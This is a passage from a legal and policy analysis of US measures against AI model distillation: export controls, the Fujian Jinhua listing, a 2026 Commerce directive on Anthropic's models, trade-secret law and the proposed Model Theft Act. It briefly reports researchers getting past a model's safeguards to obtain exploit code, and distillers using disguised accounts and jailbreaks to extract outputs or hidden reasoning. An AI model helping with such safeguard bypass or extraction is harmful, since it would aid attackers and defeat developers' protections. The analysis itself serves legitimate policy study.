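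Cloud computing is more complicated, because a customer who rents a processor never receives it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Under that advice, a company on the Entity List could rent processors that it was not allowed to buy.

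The chip rule of November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap for all companies based in China, listed or not. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule applies once a data centre gives such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity. The Business Times estimates that about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide this much. That is a small fraction of what leading developers use. Officials add up the capacity of linked data centres that share work, and they count access bought through an intermediary. The rule also covers chips already in place, so a data centre operator in Malaysia must get permission before it starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the threshold.

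A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by having someone else train its model abroad, because the licence requirement also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for Chinese entities, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Commerce introduced the rule without the usual advance notice and public comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

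The rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese developer that rented processors in Virginia would fall outside it. Its legal basis is open to question. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had this power. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

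Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, gives some idea of what a listing achieves without such a rule. BIS listed it in January 2025. Nearly two years later it was still releasing models, most recently GLM-5.4 in November 2026, and was working on a much larger one with about 3 trillion parameters. The larger model is late, but the people who spoke to The Business Times blamed American developers' improved defences against distillation and the new limits on overseas computing, not the listing. Nobody can know how far Zhipu would have got if BIS had not listed it. But the November rule seems to have hurt Moonshot, which is not listed, within days. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and a person familiar with its operations said computing capacity inside China could not make up for the loss of overseas access.

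### What it would keep

A listed company could still borrow money and sell its products, since a listing restricts only what others supply to it. An American business would need no export licence just to download a listed developer's open weights, because the download supplies nothing to the developer. A listed company would also keep the chips, servers and trained models it already had.

In most cases, export law would also let a listed company keep using American AI services. A chatbot user receives answers, not the software, so under BIS's older advice the provider has exported nothing. American developers try to keep Chinese companies off their services, but they do so through their own terms of use. Listing a company for distillation would therefore cut it off from servers and office software, but would leave the model's owner to restrict access to the answers, which are what the company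 copied.

Foreign governments sometimes go further than US law. After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators in the country not to provide infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies, according to Tom's Hardware. For a developer that depends on rented computing in South-East Asia, such advice could do more damage than the licence requirement.

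### Fujian Jinhua and Micron's secrets

Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company was set up in 2016 with state backing to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Only a few companies in the world knew how to make it well. Jinhua paid United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop the technology and pass it on. UMC then hired engineers from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the only large American maker of DRAM. Micron accused the engineers of bringing its designs and manufacturing methods to UMC.

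Commerce announced Jinhua's listing on October 29, 2018, and BIS's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) appeared in the Federal Register the next day. The listing was about as severe as one gets without a footnote designation. According to the trade-law blog International Trade Compliance Update, it required a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial and no licence exceptions. Visual Compliance, which sells export-screening software, pointed out at the time that Jinhua had not been found to have violated any export rule.

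The US Department of Commerce did not say that Jinhua had stolen anything. Its stated reason, in *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), was a "significant risk" that the company would become involved in activities contrary to national security. Jinhua was close to finishing a large factory. The department argued that the extra output, given the "likely U.S.-origin technology" behind it, threatened the long-term survival of the American companies that supply memory chips for US military systems. Officials thus relied on the risk that Chinese chips might put Micron out of business, and treated the suspected theft as background.

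On November 1, soon after the listing, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment that charged Jinhua, UMC and three people with conspiring to steal Micron's trade secrets, which prosecutors valued at up to $8.75 billion. The listing was already disrupting Jinhua's new factory, because chip factories depend on machines from a few American suppliers and on those suppliers' engineers to install and adjust them. The engineers left Jinhua's plant within days, and UMC suspended its work on the project. Jinhua had been months away from volume production, and it never became a significant producer of DRAM.

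The criminal case took much longer and had mixed results. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help the prosecution, and the Justice Department dropped the more serious charges against it. Jinhua defended itself in a US court, which Chinese companies in its position seldom do. In February 2024, after a non-jury trial, a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved their case.

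The two outcomes are compatible. UMC admitted a theft by its own staff, while the government had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what Jinhua itself had done and intended. To list Jinhua, Commerce had needed only reasonable cause to believe there was a risk. It listed the company more than five years before the verdict, which could not reverse the listing's effects. An acquittal also does not take a company off the list, because removal requires the committee's unanimous vote.

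The listing worked very well at stopping one company, though the US government never proved its accusation. The listing did much less to stop China from making DRAM. ChangXin, which BIS did not list, later became the country's leading producer.

An AI developer would be harder to stop in this way. Jinhua had a half-equipped factory and no product, and it needed American machines and engineers before it could earn anything. A company that has finished distilling a model can sell it without anything more from the United States, though the listing would make its next model slower or more expensive to build. Officials could repeat the economic argument from 2018, that cheap copies threaten the American developers on whom the military increasingly relies. That argument would be harder to make for AI, because the Pentagon can buy AI from several American companies, whereas Micron had no large domestic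 rival in DRAM.

### The AI listings of 2025

BIS gave the same military reason for listing other Chinese AI organisations in 2025 as it had for Zhipu. In March it added about 80 entities from several countries. Twelve of them, eleven in China and one in Taiwan, were developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers close to China's military industry, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. The twelve included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that publishes many of its models, and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. BIS listed both for developing large AI models and chips to support military modernisation. Most of the others supplied servers or supercomputers, including subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur.

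Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the United States would not allow adversaries to "exploit American technology to bolster their own militaries". In context, he meant hardware and other goods that Chinese organisations had bought or were trying to buy. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports accusations that Inspur illegally obtained restricted American hardware, but no accusations that any of the AI organisations had copied an American model. The article also notes that DeepSeek, which had become famous two months earlier, was not listed. China's foreign ministry called the listings "typical hegemonism" and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

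Officials can list a developer suspected of distillation for its military ties, without settling whether distillation is theft or revealing how they know about it. The proposal to list DeepSeek would have worked this way. But such a listing would be a poor way to discourage copying. Other developers could reasonably conclude that distillation is safe as long as they avoid military ties. The listed company would also have little reason to stop distilling, because its removal from the list would depend on its military ties.

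### Controls on the weights themselves

Export controls can also apply to models, to stop American developers from sending them abroad. The first attempt was the Biden administration's weights rule, which took effect on January 13, 2025, though companies generally did not have to comply until May 15, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than almost any model had used at the time, and left out open-weight models. It had its own foreign direct product rule, so it could also apply to weights produced in other countries with American technology.

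BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements, but did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. Greenberg Traurig (2026) stresses that the announcement did not affect the older licence requirement for chips going to Chinese companies.

If BIS had enforced the weights rule, prosecutors could have brought another charge against an insider who sent a model's weights to China. Even with the rule removed, a developer would probably still need permission to license its closed weights to a company listed for all items subject to the EAR, if officials regarded the weights as controlled software or technology.

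### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

Commerce went much further on June 12, 2026, when Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and given Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country.

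The letter concerned security, not copying. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

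On June 26 Commerce allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions, and Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Public access returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

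The letter matters for distillation mainly because of its legal theory, in which Commerce treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this novel in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). BIS had concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if neither the software nor its source code is transferred, and all three opinions were still on its website. Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that rule to require licences for every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers sued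 to have the directive set aside.

If the theory held, American developers would need a licence before letting a listed company use their models, which a listing does not require now. A listed company that used disguised accounts would be evading export controls as well as breaking the developer's terms. Distillation by listed companies would also fit one of the regulation's own examples, conduct that risks violating the export rules. But Commerce withdrew the directive without a ruling on whether it had the power to issue it, and compliance would be difficult even if it did. Anthropic shut off every customer in June because it could not tell which of them were foreign. A licence requirement would oblige it to identify listed companies that go to great lengths to disguise themselves.

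## Whether copying a model through its answers is theft in law

The State Department has to decide that distillation is theft before it can use PAIPA against a company, whereas Commerce can put a company on the Entity List without settling that question. In June 2026 the New York Times reported that some legal scholars think distillation breaks trade-secret law but that courts "have not explicitly decided that", according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Officials therefore have to reason from the statute and from cases about other kinds of copying.

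### The federal definition

*§1839. Definitions* (2021), in title 18 of the United States Code, defines a trade secret as business, scientific, technical or engineering information of any kind, including methods, programs, codes and compilations, in whatever form the owner keeps it. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out "through proper means". The test for economic value referred to the public until 2016, when Congress changed the wording so that it depends on what competitors know.

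The same section defines misappropriation, the basis for civil suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A company misappropriates a secret if it acquires it knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it by "improper means". Using the secret without consent in similar circumstances also counts. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and electronic espionage. They do not include independent derivation (arriving at the same information by one's own work), reverse engineering (studying a product to discover how it works), or "any other lawful means of acquisition".

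U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), or PAIPA, takes its definition of "trade secret" from section 1839, but it does not mention improper means and leaves "theft" undefined. An official could therefore argue that the exclusion for reverse engineering doesn't apply to sanctions. However, the borrowed definition refers to proper means, so anything that rivals can readily learn by reverse engineering is not a trade secret. If the reverse engineering is slow and expensive, the secret may survive, but few lawyers would call the work theft. American law uniformly accepts reverse engineering, even of products built with trade secrets, according to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook on the criminal statute.

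If Congress meant "theft" in its criminal sense, that could help the government, because the federal crime covers anyone who obtains a trade secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception", which describes disguised accounts fairly well. The thief must also know that the act will injure the owner, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. A company training a competing model could hardly deny knowing that. But under either reading, what was taken must be a trade secret.

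### Something both secret and taken

One candidate for the secret is the model's learned ability. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) quotes an analysis calling it "the aggregate of learned representations", the internal patterns that took a developer billions of dollars in computing and years of research to produce. A developer could easily show that these patterns are valuable information and that it guards them. But an ordinary distiller never gets them. It trains a different model, with different weights, until the answers are much the same, and it still does not know the original's weights or how the developer arrived at them.

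Some ways of copying a model through its answers can reveal facts that the developer has kept secret. In exact extraction, an attacker uses a model's outputs to calculate some of its actual parameters. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI services, distinguishes this from functional imitation, which is ordinary distillation. Researchers have also used outputs to infer a model's hidden dimension, a basic fact about its internal design. However, exact extraction also looks like textbook reverse engineering. The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI have described are functional imitation.

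The other possible trade secret is the answers, taken in bulk. They are information, and the distiller has them, but the developer sells them to anyone with an account. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, the model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, requires the information to be "actually secret". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that ordinary outputs fail this test. The developer's best reply is that a large collection can be secret even if each item in it is public, and the best authority for that is a case about life insurance quotes.

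Compulife sold software for comparing life insurance prices. It kept an encrypted database of rates, some of which insurers gave it before publishing them. Anyone could look up unlimited quotes on its public website. Competitors hired a hacker to collect quotes with a program, and put the 3 million to 43.5 million quotes he collected on their own websites. The first judge held that there had been no theft because each quote was public.

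The Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia, rejected that reasoning in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020). It wrote that taking enough quotes "must amount to misappropriation of the underlying secret at some point". It also said a bot may be an improper means of collecting data that a person could properly look up by hand, and compared the bot to a plane from which photographers had taken pictures of a DuPont chemical plant in an earlier case. A new judge then ruled for Compulife, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld that judgment in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024), which included about $184,000 in damages and twice as much in punitive damages.

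Tishler thinks a court could easily treat distillation the same way, but the comparison is weak in two places. Compulife's database existed before anyone queried it, and every quote came from it, so the competitors obtained part of what Compulife had encrypted. A language model writes each answer when a customer asks for it, so there is no stored collection of answers for a distiller to take. The court also relied on the difference between people and bots, because Compulife had implicitly allowed anyone to look up as many quotes as a person could. But AI developers sell API access so that programs can send questions in bulk.

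The 2024 decision helps the developers on one point. The judges did not know what share of the database the competitors had taken, but found it sufficient that they had taken enough to pose a competitive threat. A developer could offer the same kind of proof if cheaper distilled models had drawn away its customers.

But the Eleventh Circuit noted that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, "may be perfectly legitimate". It stressed that the competitors in this case had used deception, copying the exact order of Compulife's code to make its system answer them. The decision doesn't bind courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. McCarthy's *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* describes the 2020 ruling as the first by a federal appeals court in more than half a decade to expand liability for web scrapers.

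Few courts have ruled on AI itself. In January 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a claim by Rebecca Trinidad, a ChatGPT user who said OpenAI had taken secret methods she had developed in conversations with the chatbot. Because the case concerned a user's secrets, it does not settle how the law treats a developer's. But according to an article by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, judges in AI cases want to know precisely what is secret, why secrecy gives it value, and how the defendant obtained it. A developer that claimed its model's "capability" as a secret would struggle to show precisely what was secret.

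### False accounts and broken terms

If a court accepted that there was a secret, the developer would find it much easier to prove improper means, because misrepresentation is on the statutory list. In the insurance case, a competitor named David Rutstein obtained Compulife's software by sending an email that made him appear to work with a licensed customer. The Eleventh Circuit thought in 2020 that this was plausibly misrepresentation. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is a similar deception on a far larger scale. Arguing that the developer's checks were poor would not help the distiller, because the court held that reasonable precautions are enough, even if the defendant finds a way around them.

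Tishler calls it an open question whether breaking the terms of service, without lying to anyone, turns lawful study of a model into misappropriation. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic has similar restrictions, according to Tishler. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that the law's protection for reverse engineering covers people who own a product outright, not those who accept conditions and then break them. It also points out that the statute lists breach of a duty to maintain secrecy as improper. But a customer who promises not to build a rival model has not promised to keep the answers secret, and customers often publish them.

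The distiller's best defence is reverse engineering, meaning that it paid for a product, studied how the product behaves and built a competitor. Compulife, the leading precedent on bulk copying, doesn't address this defence. The competitors in that case never argued it, as the court noted in 2020, and the court applied Florida's statute, which has no express exemption for reverse engineering.

The reverse-engineering defence is weakest where the distiller hid its identity. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, treats reverse engineering as lawful only if the person obtained the product honestly, for example by buying it on the open market. The federal exclusion for reverse engineering ends with the words "any other lawful means", which suggests that Congress also had honest reverse engineering in mind. The accused Chinese companies could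 hardly have signed up in their own names, since American developers try to keep them out, and they may well lose the defence because they used false accounts. But false accounts do not make the answers secret, and without a secret the developer has no trade-secret claim.

### Weights, hidden reasoning and ordinary answers

If an employee copies a closed model's weights for a foreign company, trade-secret law applies fairly easily. The weights are secret and valuable, the employee has a duty to protect them, and the copying involves no reverse engineering. If the weights leak onto the public internet and spread widely, companies that download them later could argue that they are no longer secret, although this would not excuse the original thief.

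A hacker who steals the weights takes the same secret through electronic espionage, which is also on the statutory list of improper means. A developer that later runs the stolen model is liable if it knew or had reason to know how the seller got it. Both cases are legally easy, but officials have difficulty proving who took the file and who is using it.

It is harder to say whether copying a model's hidden reasoning is theft. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full text is a good candidate for a trade secret because it is recorded information that the developer deliberately withholds and that rivals would like to train on. Sokhansanj, who doesn't regard distillation as theft, accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained full nonpublic reasoning, the records of a model's work as an agent,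 or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, but saw no evidence in July 2026 that this was happening.

Just Security, however, writes that the three Chinese companies extracted Claude's "chain-of-thought processes". The two accounts may describe different things. Anthropic's February disclosure describes prompts that asked Claude to set out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. Claude then writes a new explanation, which may be excellent training material but isn't a copy of any hidden text. A developer would have a much stronger claim if a distiller had used a jailbreak to get the hidden text itself. One recent lawsuit included a trade-secret claim based on jailbreaking, but according to Sokhansanj, the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

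The theft argument is weakest in the most common case, where a company buys ordinary answers through disguised accounts, because the method is dishonest but the answers are for sale. The amount taken could matter, as it did for Compulife. In February, Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's share may have been close to what AI companies ordinarily do. A theory that copying becomes theft once there is enough of it would fit MiniMax far better than DeepSeek, the company that American politicians mention most.

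IAPS wants the government to consider PAIPA sanctions against all three, but it admits that treating the extracted capabilities, taken together, as a trade secret "would be a novel interpretation". The State Department could adopt that interpretation anyway, though its legal position would be stronger if its first case concerned weights or hidden reasoning.

### Contract, copyright and computer fraud

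A developer suing for breach of contract would not have to prove that anything was secret. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to extract its output automatically, and Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft* argues that contract law would put many companies in a better position than other approaches. In 2022 a judge found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, in part through contractors who used fake accounts. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a reseller opened the accounts, the developer would have to show that the reseller's agreement also bound the laboratory that bought the answers. A breach of contract also does not meet the requirements for sanctions under PAIPA.

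Copyright gives the developer almost no protection, because a distiller never sees the model's code and the answers generally have no human author who could own the copyright. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not involve enough human contribution for protection, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. The office also rejected arguments that the law had to change to counter foreign distillers. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation with the reverse engineering of video-game consoles, which courts allowed in cases brought by Sega and Sony because the defendants wanted to learn how the machines worked, not to copy creative expression. The weak copyright claim also makes the cyber sanctions order less useful against distillers, because officials would find it harder to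 describe the answers as the developer's intellectual property.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who enter computers without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use, and the court held that his improper purpose did not make this a crime under the Act. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who uses a model's answers to train a rival has probably not broken this law.

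Computer-fraud law may apply to a company that returns under a false name after the developer has banned it. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get at protected records. According to Just Security, computer-fraud charges may fit distillation more directly than trade-secret charges. The Treasury could also try to sanction a distiller that had evaded repeated bans, on the grounds of unauthorised access, as it did the hacker Zhou Shuai, though it would have to treat a paid account opened under a false name as a form of break-in.

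A private suit can also fail because of where the alleged theft took place. A federal court in Washington dismissed a trade-secret claim by Whaleco against its rival Shein in September 2025 because all the alleged misappropriation happened in China, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Unlike PAIPA, the Defend Trade Secrets Act applies to foreign conduct only if someone commits an act "in furtherance" of it in the United States. Sending millions of questions to American servers might be such an act.

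### Theft or a broken promise

Those who call distillation theft stress its scale and dishonesty. Just Security quotes the White House memorandum's phrase "acts of malicious exploitation", and IAPS calls distillation attacks "IP theft at scale". Michael Ng, a lawyer quoted in Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026), argues that distillation is not lawful merely because it is technically possible. In everyday terms they have a point, because most people would call it stealing when a company lies to get something valuable and then uses it against the owner's known wishes.

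Sokhansanj replies that a concept of theft broad enough to include every breach of a website's terms has no natural limit. Because trade-secret law applies equally to everyone, if the government defined distillation as trade-secret theft in order to punish Chinese companies, American companies could use the same definition to sue each other. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice.

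American developers also trained their models on text and images from the internet, often without permission and sometimes against the sites' terms. Musk responded to Anthropic's February accusations by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security responds that American developers can be sued in American courts, that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get around access controls, and that their technology may reach China's military. The fraud is a good legal distinction because deception makes a method improper. Possible military use is a reason to restrict a company's access to technology, but it does not show that the company took a trade secret. It supports using the Entity List or a new sanctions order much better than it supports using PAIPA, and Just Security recommends leading with those tools.

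Commentators agree more about which conduct is wrong than about what to call it. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, thinks existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against industrial-scale copying. But she opposes sanctions that depend on terms of service, because these are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. She would instead punish deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Sokhansanj also sees the fraud and evasion as the wrong, and wants the government to help developers detect and block it. Sokhansanj opposes new rights over what a model writes, arguing that they would serve AI companies more than the public.

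## The bill written for model extraction

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (the Model Theft Act) would let officials punish a foreign company for using a model's answers to copy it, without deciding whether the copying is theft. The word "theft" appears only in the bill's title. The text defines a separate wrong, the "model extraction attack", and provides for an investigation, a public list of attackers and two kinds of penalty.

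Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House as H.R. 8283 on April 15, 2026. His co-sponsor was John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China. In June Huizenga redrafted it as an amendment to a larger bill, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The two versions differ mainly in which department would run the process.

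### What counts as an attack

A model extraction attack is the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The user must also have bypassed access controls, identity checks or location limits; used false or unauthorised credentials; or broken terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's answers to build or improve another model.

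Breaking a provider's terms can therefore be enough to count as a model extraction attack. A Canadian start-up might open an account in its own name, pay what it owes, and train a small customer-service model on a few thousand answers. If the provider's terms forbid this, the start-up has carried out an attack. The bill sets no minimum number of questions, and officials wouldn't have to show that the start-up knew about the term or that the provider lost anything. The same work would be lawful with another provider's model if that provider's terms forbade only building rival frontier models.

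Officials will seldom have direct evidence of what a company did with the answers it bought, so the bill lets them infer its purpose from the circumstances. They can consider the volume, pattern, coordination and timing of the questions, whether the questions concentrate on particular abilities, whether several accounts worked together, and whether the activity matches the development timeline of another model. Thousands of linked accounts used mostly for coding questions in the months before a rival's release would be strong evidence. A software company running many automated tools could produce some of the same signs, though it would be less likely to hide who it was.

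The bill defines a closed-source model as one whose owner keeps the weights or other key information private, sets terms for its use, and gives access only through an API or another interface it controls. The owner must be a US person, but it does not need a trade secret, patent or copyright in the model, only contractual rights that let it control access. This removes the main obstacle to using PAIPA against distillers, which is having to show that they took a secret. The definition excludes American open-weight models, so a foreign company could distil one without risk under the bill.

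The definition fits stolen weights badly. Its second half refers to "such querying", although the first half mentions no querying, so the drafters apparently had in mind only copying a model by querying it. The bill's opening statement of Congress's views does list weights among the things attackers acquire. But a hacker who copied the weights would not have queried the model, and might run it without training another. Officials would still need PAIPA or the cyber sanctions order for that case.

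### Who could be a target

The penalties apply to "entities of concern". The term covers foreign people and companies based in a country of concern, those whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, and those acting under the direction or control of either. The countries of concern are China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and Russia. Commerce could add other countries that US export rules list as under an arms embargo, such as Iran and North Korea.

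The term also covers any foreign person, in any country, who carries out or attempts a model extraction attack. The Canadian start-up would therefore be an entity of concern just for distilling the model, although the bill's supporters talk almost entirely about China.

No American company can be an entity of concern, so American developers could not use the bill against each other, as Sokhansanj worries they could with a broad definition of theft. For example, the bill would not apply to xAI for distilling OpenAI's models. The bill does not define "United States person", so it is unclear whether a Chinese student at an American university, or the Californian subsidiary of a Chinese developer, would count as foreign.

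A "fraudulent account network provider" is a foreign entity that creates, sells, brokers or maintains accounts that let entities of concern use models that the owner's terms bar in their location. The bill could also target these providers, but only if they acted "knowingly and intentionally", a condition it does not apply to the distiller. Operating a tool that disguises users' locations so that people in countries of concern can use the internet freely does not by itself make an entity a provider.

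### The assessment and the public list

Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to complete an assessment with the departments on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency body that handles disputes over export licences. They would have to determine which entities of concern had ever carried out an attack, or were doing so, and which were selling accounts. They would also have to count, as far as possible, the attempts made over the previous two calendar years, examine how well available detection methods work, and identify any government agencies in the countries of concern that had given the attackers material help.

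Much of the information would have to come from the developers whose models had been copied. Commerce would have to consult them, but they would not have to take part. It would also have to set up a confidential channel for them to report attacks quickly. Within 210 days of enactment, Commerce would send Congress a report on its findings, with a classified annex if necessary, and publish a guide to detecting and preventing attacks. It would update the report every year for three years. It would also keep looking for new attacks, which the bill calls routine assessment.

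Commerce would then have to publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website for up to five years. The list would name the people and companies that either assessment identified as having carried out or directed attacks "in the past year". Being listed would have no legal effect by itself. Huizenga calls it a name-and-shame list, according to *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, a report by the Michigan radio station WIRX.

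The one-year limit could keep the best-known cases off the list. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of model extraction. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, those campaigns would be more than a year old by the time Commerce finished its assessment. Commerce could then probably name the three companies only for more recent conduct.

### Two penalties with different reach

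The bill also gives the End-User Review Committee, which decides who goes on the Entity List, 210 days to vote on whether to add the attackers it covers and those who helped them through fraudulent account networks. This clause applies only to attacks after Commerce completed its first assessment, as confirmed by a parenthetical that includes companies identified through routine assessment but not those identified in the first one.

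If Commerce used its full 180 days, the committee could vote only on attacks from the next 30 days. Commerce would have to detect those attacks, work out who was responsible and report them to the committee within those 30 days. A company just named in the main assessment would not come up for a vote unless it was caught again. The clause sets no date for later votes.

The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* suggested in April that the bill might indirectly achieve a goal of the select committee on China, which wanted Commerce to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. As drafted, the bill would do so only if the companies kept distilling after the assessment and Commerce noticed in time. This limit is probably a drafting mistake, since nothing else in the bill suggests that its sponsors wanted to spare the companies they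 had been complaining about. But the April version has the same clause, and two months of redrafting did not fix it.

The mistake does not protect those companies from being listed, because any member of the committee can already propose a listing. The clause would add an obligation to decide to existing law, and the first group of attackers would escape that obligation. Even a favourable vote might not lead to a listing. The committee approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, but the administration held it back in 2026.

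The president's power to freeze assets is wider, because the president could use IEEPA to block entities of concern identified in the first assessment as well as those found later. The bill would therefore allow DeepSeek to be blocked even if the committee had not considered the less severe penalty, whereas Just Security would leave blocking until last.

The Entity List vote extends to affiliates linked to an attacker by ownership of 50 percent or more, while the blocking clause does not mention affiliates. This omission matters little in practice, because OFAC's 50 Percent Rule already blocks companies at least half owned by blocked persons.

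Blocking would be optional, and the bill offers no milder financial sanctions like those in PAIPA. It also adds little to the president's existing powers. Under IEEPA, the president can already block foreign property by executive order after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad, as Obama did for the cyber order. Some sanctions laws waive the emergency declaration, but this bill does not. The bill would mainly help in court, where a blocked company might argue that distillation is not the kind of threat that IEEPA was meant for.

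The bill exempts sales of food, farm products, medicine and medical devices from blocking, along with humanitarian aid and the payments and transport it requires. It also exempts authorised American intelligence, law enforcement and national security work. Another exemption covers foreigners whom the United States must admit under its agreement with the United Nations, but it has no effect because the bill contains no visa ban. The bill also defines "export", "reexport" and "item", but no later provision uses them. The drafters seem to have borrowed text from other sanctions bills, or cut clauses without removing the exemption and definitions that went with them.

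Anyone who broke a blocking order would face IEEPA's usual penalties, which for a wilful violation go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. These would fall on the banks, customers and suppliers that kept dealing with a blocked company. The bill does not make extraction itself a crime.

### From State to Commerce

The April version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would have had the State Department carry out the first assessment, keep the public list and choose any additional countries of concern. The president would have blocked companies through the secretary of state. Commerce would have consulted the developers, looked for new attacks and reported to Congress, so it would have been reporting another department's findings.

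The June version gives Commerce all of this work and lets the president decide who carries out the blocking. This simplifies the process, since BIS already runs the Entity List and the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has technical staff who know the models. It also puts a department with large trade interests in charge of accusing Chinese companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records released in November, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 American AI chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then. But the State Department might not have moved faster, since it named nobody under PAIPA until February 2026, 19 months after Biden gave it the job and more than three years after he signed the Act.

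### A unanimous committee and a crowded defence bill

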